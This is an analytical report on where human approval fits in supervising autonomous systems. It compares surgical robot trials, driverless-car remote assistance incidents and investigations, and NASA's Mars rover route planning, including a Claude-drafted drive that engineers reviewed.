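| Comparison | Four surgeons, working both by hand and with a da Vinci | One pig that a surgeon sewed by hand |

On the models, STAR needed 0.17 extra attempts per stitch, compared with 0.44 for surgeons using the da Vinci and 1.03 for surgeons sewing by hand. STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly than either group, which is good evidence that the whole system sews consistently. The test was harder than sewing a motionless tube because the models moved to simulate breathing and the researchers shifted the tissue three times in each operation.

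The results are less encouraging for plan approval. STAR needed 20 corrections on the models, all during plans that the operator had approved. Saeidi and colleagues attribute them to small planning errors, inaccurate tool positions, awkward corners and shallow bites. The operator could hardly have predicted most of these problems from a row of planned stitches on a screen, and dealt with each one by interrupting the robot, moving the tool a few millimetres and restarting the robot. Choosing the plan may have prevented other errors, but the results do not include the number of bad plans that an operator rejected.

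For the live pigs, the team added more human checks. The operator adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and had to approve each firing of the needle. The team also lowered the speed limits and reduced the number of replanning steps and plan options. There had been only two options, so the operator may have had a single plan to accept or reject. In that respect, the more cautious set-up would rank as more autonomous on Lee's scale.

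STAR placed between 54% and 83% of its stitches correctly on the first attempt, depending on the pig. The surgeon's share in the control pig was 57% (12 of 21 stitches), but that sample is far too small to show that STAR was more accurate. Saeidi and colleagues mention that swollen tissue, a flexing tool and differences in the animals' size made the work harder than on models.

A week after the operations, the team tested the healed bowels by raising the pressure inside them up to 1.2 pounds per square inch. The control pig's bowel and two of the four that STAR had stitched held. The other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons in preventing leaks. That seems generous given these numbers, although the tissue had healed similarly in all five animals. With only one control, it is impossible to tell whether STAR's stitching or ordinary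 variation between pigs caused the two weak joins.

STAR averaged 62 minutes per pig, and the surgeon took 25.6. Planning (8.5 minutes) and supervision (10.2 minutes) account for about half of the difference, and much of the rest came from the low speed limits. On the models, planning and supervision took 19.7 minutes. Without them, STAR would have needed about 36 minutes, not much more than the 32 that surgeons averaged with the da Vinci. Human oversight therefore added a lot of time, but some of it went into repairing stitches, so removing the supervisor would not have saved all of it.

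An earlier version of STAR needed approval for smaller steps. *Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (2016) reports better results than expert surgeons on dead pig tissue and in living pigs. The robot worked in open surgery on bowel that the team had fixed in place outside the body. It could generate only one straight row of stitches, and the operator had to monitor every sub-step. According to Saeidi and colleagues, it completed 57.8% of stitches without adjustment.

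These trials cannot show whether approving a whole plan works better than approving each step. The 2022 robot, which reached 83% with whole-plan approval, also had better tracking, noise filtering and collision prediction than the earlier robot, and it worked in a different setting. In pigs, where its operator again approved every needle, it reached 66%.

### Approval without a complete plan

STAR's operator sees a whole row of stitches before the robot places the first one, but the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) produces no comparable preview. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SRT-H*) trained it to clip and cut the tubes that hold the gallbladder in place, a central part of removing it.

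*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the research, describes how SRT-H controls a da Vinci surgical robot with two neural networks. Every three seconds, a planning network uses five recent camera frames to write an instruction for the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also writes a corrective instruction, such as moving the right arm to the right, and a flag that determines which of the two instructions applies. A movement network then turns that instruction into about two seconds of motion.

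SRT-H completed all 17 steps on each of eight pig gallbladders outside the body, and nobody had to correct it. The robot paused while people loaded clips and changed tools. In a separate comparison with a surgeon, SRT-H moved more smoothly but took 41% longer. Eight successes in a row are impressive for such a long task, but they are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. The trial also didn't test the robot on bleeding or breathing motion, because the tissue was dead.

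To teach SRT-H to recover from its mistakes, the team recorded demonstrations in which a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position and then rescued it. A video on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once until the planning network redirects it to one. The planning network chose the right next step 97% of the time, but the right correction only 70% of the time. If each of the 17 steps had depended on a single choice, with independent errors, only about 60% of operations would have gone right. SRT-H did better because the planning network can revise its choice every three seconds.

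That protection ends when the robot does something irreversible, such as cutting the wrong tube. If its gripper misses the gallbladder, the robot can try again.

I think the best time to ask for a person's approval is just before each clip or cut. Approving the order of the 17 steps would add little because it is the same each time, and approving every instruction would mean 20 decisions a minute. The robot already pauses when someone has to load a clip or change a tool, so the extra delay could be small. But the person would need to see the tool in position, because the instruction describes only the goal. If a surgeon approved "clip the left tube" from the instruction alone, the clip applier could still close on both tubes.

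A person can also steer SRT-H by voice while it works. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication, gives examples such as "move the left arm a bit to the left". The team considers this important for unexpected situations, but the eight successful operations involved no intervention, so they provide no evidence on whether spoken commands arrive in time. If a command took effect only when the planning network next ran, it could wait up to three seconds, plus the time needed to recognise the words, so a surgeon would need a faster way to stop a blade.

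*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a supervisor who decides when to step in has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. This is harder without a complete plan. Axel Krieger, who worked on both robots, compared STAR to a car on a carefully mapped route and SRT-H to one that can drive on any road, according to The Robot Report. A supervisor would have good reason to prefer the mapped route, because they can check it in advance.

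### Live-animal trials since SRT-H

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced that a learned system had pulled back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal. The announcement gives no success rates. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026) shows two runs during live pig surgery in which a robot reached for the bowel, grasped it and pulled it back while a person controlled the other instrument. In both projects, the robot assists a surgeon who is already watching the same tissue for other reasons. That may make supervision easier than it is for someone who only monitors a robot.

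In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) had a learned system remove the appendix of live rabbits, including the cut with an electrically heated instrument. They trained the system on 849 recordings of a surgeon's hand-held instruments. Like SRT-H, it generates short movements, here 1.6 seconds at a time, rather than a complete plan.

Before each operation, the surgeon positioned the instruments and compared their starting state with the recordings. The surgeon then pressed a key to tell the robot which phase it was in: approaching to grasp, lifting, approaching to cut, or cutting. The surgeon could take back control at any moment. The keypress resembles an approval before each phase, but it also gave the robot information it needed. Yee and colleagues' network for recognising the phase from video agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of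 the time, about as often as random guessing among four phases.

The heated instrument could be switched on only when five conditions were met. The robot's request had to exceed a threshold and occur twice in a row, the cutting jaw had to be closed, the instrument had to be armed, and an interlock controlled by the operator had to permit it. Automatic limits on the arms' movement worked independently of the network.

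The robot completed three of four rabbit operations without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in an awkward configuration, and an automatic limit stopped it just after the handover, before the network had moved anything. The limit caught a problem that the earlier human check had missed, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

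The human check was also fairly loose. In two of the three successful operations, the surgeon went ahead even though only four of the six measurements of the starting state were within the range of the recordings. A check that people can override this easily provides only limited protection.

The robot also completed each operation in only 15 to 34 seconds, so the four phases of the fastest one averaged less than four seconds each. The instrument was hot for about three seconds. A surgeon who is pressing keys to advance the phases has little time to notice an error and respond, which makes the automatic conditions more important.

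### Robots that already treat patients

These learned systems have not been used on patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI in humans. But several older kinds of robot carry out approved plans in hospitals and clinics.

| Device | Who draws up the plan | What the clinician confirms | How the treatment stops |
|---|---|---|---|
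| CyberKnife, which aims radiation at tumours | Software, from the target and dose limits that clinicians enter | The radiation dose to the tumour and the organs around it | Staff interrupt the beam from outside the room, or the system pauses when the patient moves too far |
| TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee implants | The surgeon, using software and a scan of the patient | The size and position of the implant | The surgeon pauses the cutter, or the system stops when the bone shifts |
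| ARTAS, which harvests hair follicles | Software selects follicles in an area that the doctor marks | The area and the harvesting settings | The doctor pauses the robot |
| AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet | The surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound image | The outline and depth of the cut | The surgeon releases a foot pedal |

Surgical robots vary widely in how much planning they do. With AquaBeam, the surgeon draws the boundary and the machine follows it, so the surgeon confirms their own work. Lee and colleagues therefore put it at level 2. They put ARTAS and TSolution One at level 3 because the software works out a strategy for each patient. A person who checks a software-generated plan is more at risk of automation bias than one who drew the plan, though people can overlook their own mistakes too.

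The best time to approve a plan depends on how much the body part moves or changes shape. A thigh bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so a surgeon can approve an implant plan well in advance, and the robot only has to find the bone again and check that it doesn't move. Saeidi and colleagues note that CyberKnife's brain and spine targets have a similar advantage because bone surrounds them. Bowel changes shape when touched, so STAR has to plan during the operation and check the tissue after every stitch.

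AquaBeam's pedal works like the enabling switches on industrial robots. The machine stops if the surgeon steps away, whereas a pause button works only if someone presses it. The pedal is the safer default for a water jet because stopping the jet halfway does not harm the tissue.

Some devices leave the irreversible step to a person. Lee and colleagues describe Mona Lisa, a prostate biopsy robot that proposes where to take samples and lets the doctor change the plan. It then positions a guide and a stopper for the needle, and the doctor pushes the needle in. Some dental implant robots only guide and steady a drill that the dentist holds, according to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*. The dentist therefore approves the drilling as it proceeds and can stop it by not pushing. Other dental implant robots drill by themselves from a plan made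 before the operation, while the dentist supervises.

AquaBeam has some of the best clinical evidence. In the WATER trial (Gilling and colleagues, 2018), 181 men with enlarged prostates had either AquaBeam treatment or the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue by hand. After six months, symptoms had improved about equally in both groups, and fewer men had complications in the AquaBeam group (26% compared with 42%). The water jet removed the tissue in 4 minutes on average, compared with 27 minutes by hand, but the whole operation took about as long with either method (33 and 36 minutes) because setup and planning took up nearly all the time the robot saved.

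An older trial by Matthias Honl and colleagues (2003) had more troubling results. It compared hip replacements done by hand with ones done using Robodoc, the predecessor of TSolution One. Surgeons had to abandon the robot in 13 of 74 attempts. Of the 61 patients whose operation the robot completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. The robot had positioned the implants well, but when surgeons reoperated, they found damage to muscle attachments around the hip. The plan that the surgeons had approved described the implant and the bone, so they couldn't use it to check for harm to the muscles on the way in.

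Regulators rely heavily on the surgeon's approval. Lee and colleagues observe that the level 2 and 3 robots on the US market reduce risk by having the surgeon review the automatic actions and decide which to carry out. Of the 49 cleared robots they found, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. Only 19 had clinical test data, including all three at level 3. Manufacturers brought most of the 49 to market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which generally requires only non-clinical tests. The review left out radiotherapy robots such as CyberKnife.

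The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, they all require the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description is hard to reconcile with a machine that mills a thigh bone while the surgeon watches.

### Measuring the gate itself

A trial that compares a supervised robot with a surgeon tests the cameras, planning software, tools and supervisor all at once. If the robot does better, any of these could be the reason. STAR's even stitches, for example, probably come more from its planning software than from the person who clicked on a plan. WATER shows that treatment with AquaBeam works, but a surgeon drew the outline and held down the pedal for every man in that group, so the trial cannot show how much either safeguard contributed.

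Yee and colleagues came closest to isolating a human contribution, though only in simulation. When the simulated robot received the correct phase, as a perfect surgeon would supply it, it reached the point of cutting safely in 81% of 16 attempts. The success rate fell to 25% with the phase from the video network, and was 38% with a second network trained on images from the simulator. The robot therefore did much better with correct information of the kind a person could supply. However, the simulation did not test human approval, and it assumed a surgeon who makes no mistakes, whereas real surgeons sometimes press the wrong key.

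Researchers have good reasons to keep the approval gate in live animals, where a bad plan could cause serious injury, but they could easily remove it in trials on plastic models. An operator would accept or reject each plan as usual, and the robot would then carry out every plan, including the rejected ones. Researchers could then count how many bad plans and how many good plans the operator had rejected.

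A trial in pigs could feasibly test the approval of each needle if a surgeon stood ready to repair bad stitches. The robot could ask for approval for a randomly chosen half of the stitches in each animal. If approval raised the share of well-placed needles from 66% to 80%, the trial would need about 155 stitches with approval and 155 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At STAR's rate of 21 or 22 stitches per animal, that would take around 14 pigs. The real number might be somewhat higher because stitches in the same animal tend to go wrong together.

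An easier improvement would be to keep better records in trials that are taking place anyway. STAR's published count of corrections in pigs combines those an operator made before approving a needle placement with stitches that had to be repeated afterwards. Only the corrections made before approval are errors that the approval step prevented. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends that developers state the override rights, handover plan and accountable supervisor for every automated function. If trials also logged each time the supervisor used those rights, and what the robot had been about to do, even a study with four animals could provide some evidence about the approval step.

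## Road vehicles: company records and accident investigations

A driverless car revises its plan several times a second, so nobody can approve every version before the car acts on it. The companies that run these cars rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car, usually after it sends a request for help. They log these exchanges but publish little about them, so most of the public evidence comes from accidents and traffic violations. The best-known early case dates from when supervisors still sat in the car.

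### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

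- The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
- With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, so that it would not brake for false alarms.
- With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded a warning and began to slow down.

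Vasquez had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television programme, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her more slowly. Uber had left very little else to protect Herzberg. It had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking in self-driving mode, cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and seldom checked whether its drivers were watching the road. The warning came too late to help, since drivers in experiments need about 2.7 seconds on average to take over.

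The NTSB named the inattention of the safety driver, Vasquez, as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. Only Vasquez was prosecuted. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash and later sold its self-driving division to Aurora, which now runs driverless trucks.

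### What a distant person can do

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies what their remote staff do, and published the replies. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is Aurora's reply, and the other six companies sent similar letters. According to all seven letters, when a vehicle meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, a person looks at the scene and responds, and the vehicle's software decides how to move. The companies differ in how much the person can do.

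| Company | What the person can do | What the vehicle does with the response, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Follows it only if it finds a safe way to do so |
| May Mobility | Suggest a move, or approve one that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour | Checks it, and may reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's proposed plan or suggest another path | Checks again at the moment of moving |
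| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Decides whether and how to follow it |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Uses or rejects it |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Must grant access before the person can drive |

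May Mobility and Motional come closest to management by consent. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pickup area stops and sends a proposed plan to a person, who approves it or suggests an alternative, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car then checks for obstacles before it moves, so a manoeuvre that would cause a collision should go ahead only if both the person and the software miss the problem. If the person and the car can't resolve the situation, the car stays in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, and Motional may send someone to it.

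If nobody answers a request from an Aurora truck, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies on replies even less. According to Waymo's letter, its cars sometimes send requests even when they could confidently proceed, keep making their own decisions while they wait, and settle the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Such an arrangement is not really an approval gate, because the car can often go ahead without an answer.

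Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its cars in service. Tesla's letter describes this as a rare final step for moving a car out of a bad position. The person can take control only when the car is stationary or almost stationary. Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road, which lets an agent prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph at a fixed steering angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training. It seems little different from very slow remote driving, since the person chooses when the car moves and the software no longer plans the path freely.

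### Delays and staffing

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, also includes figures the office collected on *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
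| Motional | 300 from vehicle to person, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office argues that the range of delays exposes serious risks. That seems overstated when remote agents only advise the car. Working from the Philippines instead of Michigan adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip, which is little compared with the five seconds an agent might take to read and answer a question. A car at 25 mph travels about 2 metres in 0.2 seconds. Delay matters much more for remote driving, because it affects every correction the driver makes. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, so Tesla's missing delay figure is the most important one.

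Fatigue could matter more than the connection. Interiano wrote that Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, day or night, with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's staff work shifts of 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. None of the companies published error rates by time of day or hour of the shift, so outsiders can't tell whether the shorter shifts reduce errors.

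The most quoted staffing figure comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half the agents were in the Philippines, and a US team handled collisions and other complex events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, so the fleet has grown by about half since February. If the number of agents on duty had stayed the same, there would now be one for every 64 cars.

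This ratio is a poor guide to how often people intervene. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in February, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could give 8,400 answers an hour, or one every 2.8 miles. The true rate must be lower, but either one answer every ten miles or one every thousand miles would fit the published numbers.

All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive remote assistance. Waymo called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility wrote that such figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If its cars had not improved at handling these obstacles, all other requests would have had to increase about 140-fold to produce that change.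 The cars have therefore very probably improved at this task, but the total number of requests remains unknown. The chief executive of Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, wrote in November 2023 that people were assisting its cars 2% to 4% of the time.

### The Austin school bus

The clearest public case of wrong advice happened in Austin, Texas (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no central divider, and Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and dry.

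An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove past on the Waymo car's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody was hurt.

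All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The Austin case clearly casts doubt on this, as Markey's office argues, but the type of advice matters. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensor data. Waymo has published a video in which a car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. In Austin, the agent supplied a fact about the scene instead of a path. The car could check that its way was clear of pedestrians, but it relied on the agent to judge the signals, which was why it had sent the query.

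A simple calculation shows how hard such an answer is to reject. Suppose the car is 70% sure that the bus has active signals, and that agents answer wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability of active signals falls to

(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%.

A car that gave its agents' answers this much weight would treat this one as probably correct. It should still wait if illegally passing a bus is more than about 42 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, which seems plausible when children are boarding. If the car had initially put the probability that passing was illegal at 99%, the same answer would lower it to 50%, and the car should certainly wait. The obvious remedy is to ask a second agent whenever the first contradicts strong evidence, although the second may make the same mistake if the camera picture is misleading.

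The reason for the agent's wrong answer is still unknown. Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information, but neither seems a likely explanation. The agent worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who needed only a local licence were overseas. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left, so a picture a fraction of a second old would also have shown them. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

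Waymo has publicly defended its overall record more than this one answer. It says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman, who has researched self-driving safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse. On East Oltorf Street, at least, several human drivers did worse than the Waymo car did before it received the agent's answer.

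### The federal inquiry

Waymo had a problem with school buses before the Austin agent's mistake. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025 after a news report that a car had failed to remain stopped for a bus. Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release from August caused the problem. The software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive the car on to get it out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations. It finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case.

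The violations continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools another six. NHTSA still has to determine the causes of the later incidents. In the 12 January case, the car did stop and a person then told it that the signals were not active, so the incident was not simply a failure of the software fix. If several of the others followed the same pattern, another update to the car's software alone would not solve the problem.

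Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police can issue citations only for violations that someone records. Koopman points out that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, while those from Atlanta depended on witnesses. The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Waymo refused.

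### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm this first. Waymo later wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited at junctions for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

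Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can be far too low when every car sends the same question. Suppose each of 700 cars reaches a dark junction after every minute of driving and always requests help, and each of 70 agents takes 30 seconds to answer. The agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every five minutes and spends four of those minutes stopped.

A single car waiting at a junction is usually a minor nuisance, but a few dozen can block fire engines. Waymo gave its cars information about power failures so that they could cross more decisively. It also relaxed its rules on human confirmation because they dated from when its fleet was smaller and did not scale. The 7,000 successful crossings support that decision, although Waymo did not publish how many of them a person had confirmed or how many confirmations had corrected the car.

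### Moving after a crash

A crash creates a different need for human judgment, because moving the car afterwards may be helpful or disastrous. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a collision with the side of the car and, without waiting for a person's approval, began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7 mph.

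The car should have stayed still until someone had looked underneath it, although pulling over is normally a sensible way to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise later changed the software of 950 cars so that they would stay still after similar collisions. By then, California had suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because regulators said Cruise had not fully disclosed the dragging. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

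An approval gate might have helped, because a person looking at the camera images could have told the car not to move. But that person would have had to locate the pedestrian within seconds, while the car waited in the road for an answer. Waymo's letter describes cars that alert staff to a collision within about 100 milliseconds but are designed to pull over whether or not a person confirms. This design still relies on the software to recognise when the car should not move.

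In a more recent crash, a remote agent was involved before the car moved again. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a nine-year-old ran out between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, then stopped in its lane. The agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistance could hardly have prevented the collision, because at that speed the car would have travelled more than a metre before a picture of the child reached the agent in Michigan.

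### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Remote staff have even less time to advise a car on a freeway. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and stopping in its lane to wait for an answer would be dangerous. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. It also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

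The problem returned between 1 October and 6 November, when eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered lanes closed off with cones three days later. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been driving on them in five of its 13 operating areas.

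Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and the one for closed lanes had no permanent remedy yet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and nothing published about them suggests that a remote agent told a car to enter a closed lane. The extra remote assistance added in June did not stop the later incidents, but it was meant for cars already inside a construction zone, and a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will not request help before entering it.

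The second recall does involve human instructions, though they came from a police officer at the scene. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection and that something then temporarily obstructed the officer before a collision. Waymo had completed a software update for this by 6 November. The published account does not mention remote assistance. The failure resembles acting on an expired approval, because an officer's signal to go is valid only until the officer changes it, and the car may not have been able to see whether the signal had changed. A cautious car would stop when it loses sight of the officer, unless it is already in the middle of the intersection, where stopping creates another hazard.

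### What incident reports leave out

These cases show that remote advice can be wrong and that problems can also arise without it. They cannot show whether remote assistance makes driving safer overall, because when correct advice prevents an accident, the police and the NTSB have nothing to investigate.

| | The person answers correctly | The person answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The car alone would have acted correctly | The trip continues, perhaps after a delay | The person causes an error |
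| The car alone would have made an error | The person prevents an error | The error happens anyway |

Suppose agents answer a million questions in a month, get 1,000 wrong, and the cars always follow their answers. Suppose also that the agents are equally reliable on all questions. If the cars alone would have got 1% of the questions wrong, the agents prevent 9,990 errors and cause 990. If the cars alone would have got only 0.05% wrong, the agents prevent about 500 errors and cause about 1,000. The cars make 1,000 errors in both cases, so even a complete list of incidents would not show whether the agents greatly reduced the number of errors or increased it.

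Fleet-wide crash statistics don't show how good the remote staff's advice is either. Waymo told Markey that its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over their first 127 million miles. That figure covers the software and the remote staff together, so it could hide the effects of both good and bad advice. It also excludes violations that don't involve a crash, such as the Austin case. The public knows about the wrong answer in that case largely because the school bus had cameras and the NTSB was already examining similar incidents.

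The companies have much of the missing data. Waymo logs every interaction and scores its agents for correctness, and May Mobility and Tesla also review how their remote staff perform. They could publish the number of requests, the share of answers that changed what the vehicle did, the error rate in their audits, and how often the vehicle rejected advice. Markey asked for some of these figures, including the share of sessions in which a person altered the driving plan, but received none.

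Waymo could compare its cars' decisions with its human agents' answers without a new road experiment. Its cars resolve most requests for help before anyone answers. Agents could finish answering a random sample of these requests without seeing what the car did, and reviewers could later check both against the recordings. Waymo could then measure how often the agent would have corrected the car and how often the agent was wrong when the car was right. The sample would contain too many easy requests, since the car had managed without help, so reviewers would also need to examine requests for which the car waited.

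## Spacecraft, drones, work machines and weapons: designs compared

Messages between a Waymo car and the agent who answers its questions take a fraction of a second, and the car can often stay where it is while it waits. Other robots are much farther from their supervisors, move much faster or cannot safely stop, so their designers have to put the human decision at a different point.

### Mars rovers

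Mars is about 225 million kilometres from Earth on average, according to NASA, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to travel that far. In December 2025 the planets were 362 million kilometres apart, so the one-way delay was about 20 minutes. If an engineer had noticed a hazard in a picture from the Perseverance rover and immediately sent a stop command, the picture and the command would have taken a total of about 40 minutes to arrive. At its top speed of about 4 centimetres per second, the rover would have driven almost 100 metres in that time.

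Approval therefore happens on Earth, and the rover must stop itself. Human planners study the terrain, mark waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart and send the route. Between waypoints, software called AutoNav steers around obstacles that the rover's cameras can see. Onboard limits halt the drive if the rover tilts too far or its wheels slip too much. The slip limit reflects a 2005 incident in which an earlier rover, Opportunity, kept spinning its wheels in a sand ripple because it was not checking whether it was still moving. Engineers needed more than five weeks to free it.

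Standing still is a good safe state for Perseverance, which runs on nuclear power. It was a worse one for the solar-powered rover Spirit, which got permanently stuck in soft sand in 2009. Spirit could not tilt its panels towards the low winter sun, and it stopped communicating in 2010.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet that a generative AI model had planned. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's Claude model. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* and NASA's account together describe the process.

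1. The engineers gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures and slope data from orbit, and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own waypoints.
3. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which the rover's operators use.
4. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands suited the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards.
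5. They reviewed the route, made minor changes and sent it to Mars.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Anthropic describes one change to Claude's route, in a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The engineers divided the route there more finely than Claude had. Pictures from the rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and Claude had not seen those pictures.

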